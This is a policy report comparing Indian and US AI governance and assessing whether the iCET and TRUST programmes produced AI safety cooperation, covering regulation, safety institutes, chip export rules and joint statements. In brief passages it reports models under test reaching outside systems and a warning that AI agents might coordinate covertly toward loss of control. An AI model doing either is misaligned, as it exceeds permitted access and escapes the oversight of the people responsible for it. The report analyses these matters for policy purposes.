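# AI Governance in India and the United States: Agreement, Disagreement, and What iCET and TRUST Did

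## How does each country govern AI?

The US-India initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) was a technology cooperation programme that President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in May 2022. The two countries' national security advisers ran it until January 2025. President Donald Trump and Modi replaced it in February 2025 with TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). Both programmes covered AI, semiconductors, defence and other fields.

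In this report, safety cooperation means joint testing of AI models, shared evaluation methods, common safety standards, or the exchange of information on risks and incidents. It does not include chip sales, research grants or training schemes. Safety cooperation requires each country to have a body that tests models and some standards or rules worth aligning, so this section starts with domestic policy.

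Neither country has a general AI law as of 6 December 2026. Both governments have preferred light-touch regulation, which relies on existing laws, voluntary measures and sector regulators instead of a general AI law with licences and penalties. The term "light-touch" leaves out much of how each country governs AI, and Indian ministers have begun to move away from the approach.

### India's guidelines

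India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. A committee that the ministry had set up in July wrote them. Its main legal judgement was that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage, because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, using a deepfake (a realistic AI-made image, video or voice) to impersonate someone already breaks the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The committee wanted sector regulators, such as the central bank in finance, to govern how people use AI, and it did not want anyone to regulate the underlying technology.

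The committee did find gaps in Indian law. The Information Technology Act of 2000 shields "intermediaries" from liability for what their users post, provided they do not select or modify it. A chatbot that composes its own answers probably does not qualify, and the committee asked for an amendment to settle who is liable for what. Another gap is more particular to India, where a model that reads medical scans could help people get round the ban on sex selection by revealing the sex of a foetus.

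The document opens with seven principles, or *sutras*: trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The committee adapted them from a central bank report on AI in finance. Most are hard to disagree with, but "innovation over restraint" sets a priority, since it means that responsible innovation wins over caution when other considerations balance.

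The institutions matter more for safety cooperation. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries, advised by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AI Safety Institute would do research, draft standards and test systems, while sector regulators would keep all enforcement powers. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office dated 15 February 2026, adds that the institute should work with international bodies and develop metrics and benchmarks. The summary is not quite consistent about whether the institute exists, since one passage lists it among new institutions to establish and another says it needs adequate resources. In the November document, the head of MeitY, S. Krishnan, wrote that the IndiaAI Mission (the government's AI funding programme) had already set it up.

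According to PIB, the new bodies, an India-specific risk framework and voluntary commitments come first. Common standards, amendments to existing laws and a national database of AI incidents follow in the medium term, and new laws for emerging risks come last. The committee therefore left room for binding rules, and it expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured.

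An earlier subcommittee published a draft for comment in January 2025. Its eight principles resembled the international lists of the time, and included one on privacy and security and one on human-centred values and "do no harm". The November version has no separate principle for privacy and adds "innovation over restraint". The draft also proposed a coordinating committee of ministries and a technical secretariat inside MeitY, which would run the incident database. The November version keeps the coordination and the database, but assigns the technical work to the AI Safety Institute and the advisory work to outside experts. Both versions rely on existing law, so they differ mostly in emphasis and in which bodies do the work.

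### Public computing and public infrastructure

India's government regulates AI lightly but funds it directly. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. The mission mainly offers subsidised access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models. The committee counted 38,231 GPUs at the end of August 2025, and PIB reported "38,000+" in February 2026, against a target of 100,000. Those two figures suggest that the stock barely grew in half a year. AIKosh, the mission's platform for sharing data and models, grew faster, from 1,500 datasets and 217 models to more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models.

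The next expansion is at the tender stage. On 8 October 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, put the demand at 10,000 more GPUs, with a first tender for 5,000, according to *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the government would guarantee use of the GPUs for up to five years. This guarantee would move the risk of idle chips from the supplier to the state.

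The mission also funds "sovereign" models, meaning models that Indian firms build and control. In the first phase, it backed four startups and covered up to a quarter of their computing costs. It provided 40% of that support as grants and 60% in exchange for equity.

This approach draws on digital public infrastructure, an idea that Indian officials bring to almost every discussion of technology. The term means shared, state-backed digital systems on which public and private services run. One example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India, a body that banks own and the central bank supervises. To pay, a shopper opens a payment app, scans the shop's code and types a PIN. The app sends the instruction to UPI's central switch, and within seconds the shopper's bank debits the shopper's account and the shop's bank credits the shop's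 account. Private companies compete to provide the apps, but none of them owns the switch.

UPI is also an example of what Indian officials call "techno-legal" regulation, in which software enforces the rule. The central bank requires two separate proofs of identity for a digital payment, and UPI blocks any payment that lacks either a registered phone or a correct PIN. No inspector has to look for breaches afterwards. The committee recommended the same approach for AI in content authentication, privacy and bias.

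It is doubtful how far the idea applies to AI. It seems most likely to work for privacy, and on 31 October 2026 Krishnan launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). A system can check whether a PIN is right, but nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model treats people fairly or will behave safely in a new situation. The committee conceded that malicious users can get round even watermarks.

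### How light is India's touch?

MeitY's best-known attempt to control AI models lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Startups and investors objected, and the minister responsible said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could create a licensing duty. On 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement, and India has not tried to license models since. The new version of the advisory asked only that platforms label such models as possibly unreliable.

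India's rules on synthetic media are much firmer. In October 2025 MeitY proposed that labels cover at least a tenth of any AI-generated image. The final rules, notified on 10 February 2026, dropped the fixed size but kept a prominent label and added embedded metadata where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. Platforms must also remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, down from a general limit of 36 hours, The New Indian Express reported. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its immunity for what users post. The nearest American federal rule, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove content and applies only to intimate images published without consent.

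Data protection law is broader still, though most of it does not yet apply. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, which allows fines of up to ₹250 crore (about $28 million). The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, and the main duties are due to start eighteen months later, in May 2027. The committee listed several questions about AI that the act leaves open, including how far developers may train on personal data that is already public, and whether a law that limits data use to a stated purpose can fit systems whose uses nobody knows in advance.

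On copyright, the government moved towards more intervention and then stopped. The November committee leaned towards an exception that would let developers mine text and data, with some protection for rights holders. In December 2025 a separate committee, under the department for industry, proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, authors and publishers could not refuse, and a central body would collect royalties from developers and distribute them. A second working paper was due by February 2026. It had not appeared by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

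"Light-touch" therefore fairly describes how India treated developers of AI models up to the middle of 2026, but not how it treated platforms that carry AI-generated content.

### The United States from Biden to Trump

Biden first secured voluntary safety commitments from fifteen leading AI firms in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). He built on these commitments with the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order mostly instructed federal agencies, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The important exception used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies training models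 with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order and ended the reporting duty it had imposed. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under the order.

Biden's Commerce Department created an AI testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal agency for measurement and standards). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He asked its staff to sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, look for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and assess the AI systems of rival countries. He also asked them to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

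CAISI and India's AI Safety Institute both work on tests and standards, and neither can compel companies to act. CAISI concentrates on national security, while the Indian institute's mandate gives equal weight to bias and to models that suit India's languages and cultures. Joint work on evaluation methods would fit both mandates, but agreeing on a common list of what to test for would take more negotiation.

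In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership abroad, including exports of American AI. The administration wanted to remove federal rules that slowed AI down. It also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models, the most capable at any given time, for national security risks, and Trump's policy has included both deregulation and testing since then.

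The plan also discouraged state AI regulation by asking agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award certain federal funds. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such regulation from a budget bill. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so whether these laws stand depends on the courts and Congress. In the meantime, the strongest American legal duties on frontier developers come from the states, and a comparison of only the two national governments can miss them.

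### Voluntary controls in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The policy shift is real but limited. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the framework voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so foreign governments and other outsiders had no public text to compare with their own methods.

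On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's name for AI in general. *AI by any other name* (Dickey) reports that legal definitions are unchanged for now, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI".

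*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Banks have used much the same arrangement for years. The signatories also agreed that their models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems.

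None of this is law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The signatories did accept in the text, however, that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

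The administration's AI task force set the accord's first deadlines on 3 December 2026, when it met the six companies. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting by that day, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). A larger gap, which Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, is that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As of 6 December, the accord has produced a timetable for setting up controls, and the first evidence of whether companies keep to it will come at the end of the month.

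Congress could make such promises legally binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. None had become law as of 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws.

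### India's turn towards a law

On 19 July, IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quoted Krishnan as saying that the United States had been the loudest voice against regulation, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". If he meant the June order, he overstated it, because that order is voluntary. He concluded that India needed guardrails that AI platforms "must follow", in rules that did not stifle innovation.

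On 8 October Vaishnaw went further, saying that the time had come for an AI regulatory framework and promising a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject. At a conference in New Delhi on 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language daily, reported the same plan to consult on legislation, and its headline was that a law would come soon. As recently as 19 December 2025 the government had told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single law across sectors at that stage.

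India's stated position on binding rules changed in the second half of 2026. It is harder to tell whether its position on frontier risk changed. On 8 October, Vaishnaw named the dangers as deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users and psychological disorders, most of which come from AI already in wide use. The November 2025 committee had been more explicit about advanced systems, warning that AI agents might coordinate covertly and cause a "disruptive loss of control". But Vaishnaw also urged the countries with the leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. Shared evaluation is a form of safety cooperation, though he made only a general appeal and announced no agreement with Washington.

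He also wanted industry to take "the primary responsibility" for these risks, and repeated that law alone could not regulate AI. An Indian statute could therefore rely heavily on technical standards and companies' own controls, which would make it more like the American accord than one might expect of a law.

The consultation paper missed its deadline. On 6 December 2026, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models, and linked it to worldwide concern over AI and encryption. Officials and the six companies had discussed the same concern in Washington three days earlier, and repeated the government's view that recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Frontier models have begun to affect the timing of India's rules, but MeitY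 has not yet published a draft that would show whether they will affect the content.

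## What did iCET do for AI safety?

iCET gave the two governments a regular occasion to discuss AI, and some research grants came out of it. The published accounts of its meetings contain promises about trustworthy AI, but no joint test of a model, shared evaluation method or common standard.

### How the programme worked

The US and Indian national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, chose iCET's priorities, and their staffs coordinated the ministries and agencies responsible for the work. Attendees at the first meeting, in Washington on 31 January 2023, included the heads of both countries' space agencies, the director of the US National Science Foundation and senior officials from MeitY, according to the White House.

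iCET was never a single agreement. Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, explained that it had several streams of cooperation and that nobody should expect one deal at the end. Rudra Chaudhuri directs Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi whose researchers followed the programme throughout.

The reviews were supposed to be roughly annual but fell behind schedule. Sullivan and Doval planned to meet again in New Delhi later in 2023, but only their deputies met there that December. The two advisers held their second meeting in June 2024, almost 17 months after the first, and their last in January 2025.

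iCET also covered many subjects besides AI. One of the 18 main items in the January 2023 announcement concerned AI standards, and the others ranged from jet engines to planetary defence.

### The promises on trustworthy AI

That item was iCET's most specific promise on AI safety. The two sides agreed to coordinate on "common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI". A benchmark is a fixed set of tests, so two countries that share one can compare their results directly. But the full sentence also referred to "drawing from global efforts" and to "consensus, multi-stakeholder standards", which sounds more like working together in international standards bodies than building a joint US-Indian test. The sentence didn't include a deadline or an agency to do the work.

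Modi's state visit in June 2023 produced a broader pledge. In the White House's *Joint Statement from the United States and India* (2023), the leaders acknowledged "significant risks" from AI and committed to collaborate on "trustworthy and responsible AI, including generative AI". They also promised to work on education, jobs, commercial opportunities and bias, but did not repeat the promise on standards and benchmarks. In the White House fact sheet for the visit, the project closest to responsible AI was a research centre at IIT Madras, an Indian university, which had Google rather than the US government as its partner.

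In early 2024, outside experts still saw common standards as unfinished work. In *Advancing the India-U.S. Partnership on AI*, Mohanty and Singh (2024) drew on closed-door discussions that Carnegie India had held alongside the deputies' review. They proposed global benchmarks for testing the safety of large language models before they reach consumers, and a common scheme for classifying AI systems by function and risk of harm. They also expected the two countries to diverge somewhat on regulation, and thought each might build its own "sovereign" AI infrastructure.

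Neither proposal appeared in the results of the June 2024 meeting. The White House listed four items under quantum technology, AI and high-performance computing: visits to American laboratories and a workshop on cryptography, further quantum work, a grant competition, and an Indian computing centre's membership of an American-led information exchange. None concerned AI safety or standards. Elsewhere in the announcement, the White House mentioned that military experts had held exchanges on AI in May 2024, but did not say whether the experts discussed risks.

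In June 2023 the United States promised its "best efforts" to get India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing into the exchange, and a year later the centre was a member. Readers can trace this promise from start to finish, unlike the one on AI standards.

### What followed

The clearest result was research funding, though not much of it went to AI. In June 2024, the US National Science Foundation and India's Department of Science and Technology announced a first tranche of joint grants for telecommunications, connected and autonomous vehicles, and machine learning. The grants were worth nearly $5 million, about 0.4% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. According to the White House, Biden and Modi announced 11 awards worth just over $5 million from the same two agencies in much the same fields when they met in September 2024, but these are probably the same grants.

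The leaders also announced 12 awards, worth nearly $10 million, that the National Science Foundation had funded with MeitY. The listed fields were chips, communications, green technology and transport. A separate endowment fund, which had launched a $2 million programme for AI and quantum technologies in 2023, made 17 awards. Some of these projects may have studied how to make AI more reliable, but the announcements did not describe any as safety research.

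The pledge on digital public infrastructure got further than the one on standards. In June 2023 the leaders said they would explore a partnership to help developing countries build such systems, with safeguards for privacy and data security. They launched it in September 2024 as the US-India Global Digital Development Partnership, but named no system that it had built. By then the emphasis had moved to private companies and the "responsible use of emerging digital technologies in Asia and Africa".

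Neither government publicly credited iCET with a common AI standard or benchmark, but that doesn't prove officials did nothing on AI standards. Governments use fact sheets to publicize what they want noticed, and technical work on standards is slow and dull to announce. Both countries belong to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee that writes AI standards, and their delegates could have coordinated there without the White House announcing it.

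More cooperation on AI safety was possible at the time. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed to have their AI safety institutes test models together. That November, the institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The network that India did not help found

On 20 November 2024, in San Francisco, the United States also convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which governments would share research and develop common ways of testing models. India was not among the founding members, which were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

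Neither India nor the other members have explained publicly why India did not join. India had no institute yet, because the government announced its own only on 30 January 2025, but that did not necessarily rule out joining, since Kenya joined without one. India could presumably have done the same if both New Delhi and the other members had wanted it.

Because India was absent from the network, it missed joint testing that it had an interest in and could have contributed to. The network began with a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1, which covered the model's performance in several languages. In 2025 its members published a larger exercise in ten languages, including Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak. Testing models in Indian languages is part of the Indian institute's mandate.

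In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. India was still not a member then, and there is no clear public record of it joining since.

### The last meeting and the diffusion rule

Sullivan flew to New Delhi for the final iCET meeting on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Biden left office. Safety returned to the agenda, at least in words. The White House listed two AI items among the programme's "significant achievements", although both were still under way. One was a framework for the two countries to invest in each other's AI and for "aligning protections around the diffusion of AI technology". The other combined national security uses of AI with "promoting safe, secure, and trustworthy development", wording close to the title of Biden's 2023 executive order.

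"Diffusion" here means the spread of advanced chips and models to other countries. The protections were meant mainly to keep this technology from rivals such as China, which is different from checking whether a model is safe to use.

A week later, on 13 January, the US Commerce Department announced its own protections. The diffusion rule required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training), according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies in the top tier could buy chips almost freely, while countries in the bottom tier, such as China and Russia, could not buy them at all. India was in the middle tier and faced limits, according to Hsiao's *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export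 controls test tech ties*. Japan and Australia, which belong to the Quad with India and the United States, were in the top tier.

The limits would have hurt some buyers more than others. A middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs through ordinary licences up to 2027, but a company that met American security conditions could apply for a separate and much larger allowance. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, calculated that one approved company could install up to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in India in 2025, and the equivalent of 320,000 by 2027. The rule limited total processing power rather than the number of chips, so a company that chose the newer B200 would reach its 2025 limit at about 43,500 chips.

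These numbers were large by Indian standards. The ordinary country quota would have covered the IndiaAI Mission's whole stock in August 2025, even if every GPU had counted, though it might not have covered the mission's target of 100,000. The rule was a greater threat to companies that hoped to build very large data centres in India.

Indian industry objected on those grounds. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, warned that the rule could affect data centres needing hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to KNN India's *U.S. AI Chip Export Restrictions Threaten India's AI & Tech Growth* (2025). In a statement quoted by Republic World (2025), he said that uncertainty over licences could hold back large projects, but added that the incoming Trump administration would have time to change the rule before companies had to comply. India Seatrade News,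 a minor trade site, quoted him as saying that industry had already raised the matter with MeitY.

Chandak was right about the timing. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS, the department's export control bureau, said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". India was one of those countries, but the announcement did not name it, and there is no good evidence that Indian lobbying decided the matter.

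The legal withdrawal took much longer. GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. A new export rule formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not to India.

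The diffusion rule never limited India's purchases in practice, but it showed how little the promise to "align protections" had settled. The White House's account of the January meeting mentioned neither tiers nor quotas, and a week later the United States decided India's position under the rule by itself.

### Was iCET too broad?

In a study for Carnegie India, Chaudhuri and his colleague Konark Bhandari judged that iCET had succeeded in its priority areas, including AI. They also found that it had built "bridges" between the two countries' technology sectors that would probably outlast the people who built them. ThePrint's *Carnegie India report on iCET highlights successes & strategic path forward* (2024) summarised the study that October. Chaudhuri and Bhandari advised against giving iCET too much formal structure, because its looseness had let officials move quickly. They also recognised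 that having no structure could be harmful, which mattered because an American election was days away.

That verdict deserves some weight because the authors knew the programme well. But Carnegie India is a friendly observer, since it hosts its annual technology summit with India's foreign ministry. The study also appeared before the diffusion rule, the worst moment in the AI part of the relationship. Most importantly, success at building ties between technology sectors does not show success at safety cooperation.

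Sceptics think that iCET tried to do too much. Even Carnegie India (2023), which called the initiative "clever, agile, and far-sighted", warned that officials would have to make hard choices from a "laundry list" of possible subjects. AI standards were at a disadvantage because no company or agency was pressing for a shared AI benchmark, whereas the jet engine project had a manufacturer waiting for its application to be approved.

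Carnegie India responded that iCET was broad by design, because a national security council can bring together agencies that a single ministry cannot, and so overcome obstacles between them. The jet engine deal supports this argument, since it required approvals from several parts of the US government, including Congress, and India got the waivers it needed.

This answer fits a permit stuck between two agencies better than it fits AI safety. For most of iCET's life, India had no body whose job was to test AI models, and the American institute existed only from late 2023. A narrower programme might have led India to create such a body sooner, or to send officials to the international network without one, as Kenya did. As it was, nobody in either government had clear responsibility for the promise on AI standards, and the two countries had no joint project on AI safety when Biden left office.

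## What changed when TRUST replaced iCET?

TRUST made AI a larger part of the US-India relationship than iCET had, and it came with a deadline, but its AI agenda was narrower. The two governments mostly promised to build American AI infrastructure in India, whereas under iCET they had at least promised to work on trustworthy AI and common standards. None of TRUST's published terms provides for safety cooperation.

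### The terms of February 2025

Trump and Modi launched TRUST on 13 February 2025 in a joint statement, published in full on the Indian prime minister's website (PMINDIA, 2025). Its "central pillar" was a US-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure, which the governments would write with private companies by the end of the year. In it, they would set milestones and identify what was holding back big "U.S.-origin" AI projects in India, whether the problem lay in finance, construction, electricity or network links. The leaders also promised to encourage investment in data centres, cooperate on access to processors, and support new AI models and applications. The "protections and controls" they mentioned were for keeping the technology out of the wrong hands.

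Much of iCET continued under TRUST, which covers semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology, space and defence. The US National Science Foundation gained a new Indian partner for joint research in fields including machine learning. ORF America's *Why Technology Alliances Matter* describes TRUST as iCET under a new name, with a sharper focus on AI. The Wire, an Indian news site, also described iCET as having been "rebranded".

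That is fair for most of the programme, but not for AI. The 2025 statement contains nothing on trustworthy AI, shared benchmarks, bias or the risks of AI, although Biden and Modi had covered most of these in June 2023. Nobody involved has publicly explained the omission. Carnegie India's *100 Days of TRUST and Trump* reports that one negotiator found the technology section "relatively easier" to agree than the rest, which suggests that neither side fought hard to keep the older language.

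### The roadmap

On 10 April 2025, Carnegie India brought together officials from both countries, companies and lawyers to suggest what the roadmap should contain. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that participants wanted looser American limits on chips, reliable electricity for data centres, public financing, and a single office to clear projects. They also wanted a joint statement supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The proposal closest to safety was a certification system that would judge whether an AI system was fair, or fit for a particular use. Even this was suggested as a lighter alternative to making developers disclose their training data.

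The two countries did not publish a roadmap by the end of 2025. On 18 February 2026, the news agency ANI still said they had committed to produce it by the end of 2025, in *US AI Advisor Urges India to Leverage American Innovation for Citizen Tools* (2026). That is weak evidence by itself, since agencies often reuse old background paragraphs. A speech by the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, is more informative. He spoke at a TRUST event at IIT Delhi, an Indian university, on 29 May 2026, according to ThePrint's *US sees India as ‘new centre of power’* (2026).

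In what appears to be a transcript of that speech, *India-US Trade Deal*, Gor said that "as part of the roadmap" the two governments and industry had identified regulatory changes that would make it easier to build data centres in India. He named no document or milestones. Officials therefore seem to have done some of the work, but there is no clear public record of the roadmap.

Gor measured success by investment instead. He cited $35 billion that Amazon expects to invest in India by 2030, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and about $15 billion from Google. Together these are more than fifty times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. It is hard to tell how much of this money TRUST attracted. The companies had commercial reasons to build in India, and India's 2026 budget gave foreign investors in data centres a 21-year tax holiday, according to the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026).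 The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, wrote the document with ORF America, the Washington affiliate of an Indian think tank.

### The tariff dispute

Relations between India and the United States soured six months after TRUST began. In August 2025, the Trump administration raised the effective tariff on Indian imports to 50%, citing India's purchases of Russian oil, according to ITIF's *Reducing Trade Friction Can Strengthen the U.S.–India Technology Partnership* (2025). That November, SCSP and ORF America held a meeting of officials and companies in New Delhi. SCSP's *The U.S.–India AI Moment* reports that the first message the visitors heard was that "a degree of trust had been broken". Participants had begun to doubt whether Washington was reliable, though companies in both countries remained optimistic.

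The damage to the technology work is harder to establish. *Sustaining Momentum in U.S.-India Technology Ties*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, judged that tariffs were unlikely to halt cooperation but that political distractions could slow it. Some projects continued. Gor mentioned a joint forum on advanced materials held in Washington in August 2025, the month of the tariff increase.

India was also missing from Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, when it began in December 2025, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted. India joined on 20 February 2026, two weeks after the governments announced a framework for an interim trade deal. The timing suggests that the tariff dispute held back technology cooperation, but no official has said so or blamed the dispute for the missing roadmap.

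### The AI Opportunity Partnership

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration during the New Delhi AI summit, becoming the coalition's tenth member, according to The Wire. India and the United States also issued a joint statement on a US-India AI Opportunity Partnership, which IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* describes as a bilateral addendum to the declaration. Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) reproduces the text.

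In the introduction, both governments said they wanted to leave "the paralysis of fear" behind and embrace "the dynamism of AI opportunity", and that a significant risk for the free world was "not the advancement of AI, but the failure to lead it". They had left safety out in 2025, and now they were arguing against making it a priority. They presented this as an echo of TRUST, although the 2025 statement does not mention fear. The wording also fit poorly with India's own guidelines, published three months earlier, in which MeitY's committee had warned of a loss of control over AI agents.

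On regulation, the two sides "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that favour innovation and investment. "Pledge" is the strongest verb in the document; elsewhere the governments only "plan", "seek" or "intend" to act. But they did not define a pro-innovation regime, rule out any kind of law or say what would happen if either broke the pledge. Almost any government can describe its regulation as good for innovation. Less than eight months later, Vaishnaw promised an AI framework focused mainly on safety, apparently without seeing a conflict.

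The clause on regulation also contains the only phrase close to safety. The governments want developers and startups to "test, deploy, and scale rapidly to build secure and trusted AI ecosystems". In context, "test" means companies quickly trying out their own products on the way to market. "Trusted" appears twice more, once for collaboration and once for semiconductors, where it mainly refers to who the partner or supplier is. An official could cite the phrase to support starting joint evaluations, but it doesn't specify who should test which models, or for what.

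In the remaining clauses, the governments plan to cooperate on energy, minerals, skilled workers and chips, and they want venture capital and research to flow between the two countries. The passage on data centres, processors, models and applications repeats the 2025 statement almost word for word, but omits the reference to protections and controls and does not mention the roadmap.

### The milder statement of June 2026

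A milder document with nearly the same name followed in June. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026) that the governments of 35 countries and regions signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at the second Pax Silica Summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. India was among the signatories, according to PTI's report in Deccan Chronicle, *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). The US State Department published the full list on 26 June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

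The text, which Japan published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, mentions neither the paralysis of fear nor a failure to lead. The signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that promote innovation, whereas India and the United States had pledged to adopt such regimes themselves. "Fair competition" replaces "free enterprise", and workers, citizens and communities appear alongside startups among the people whom regulation should empower. The signatories also endorsed innovation in both open and closed models, which partly meets what participants at Carnegie India's meeting had wanted from TRUST.

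However, the purpose stayed the same. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). The June text has no provision for testing models or reporting incidents either. It shows that a government could join Washington's AI coalition without condemning fear, but India had already signed the stronger version.

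### Secure supply chains and safe models

American and Indian officials often talk about "security" and "trust" in AI, which can make their agreements look more like safety cooperation than they are. In the Lithuanian government's version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". In practice, the declaration is about securing a reliable supply of the things AI depends on, such as energy, minerals and chips.

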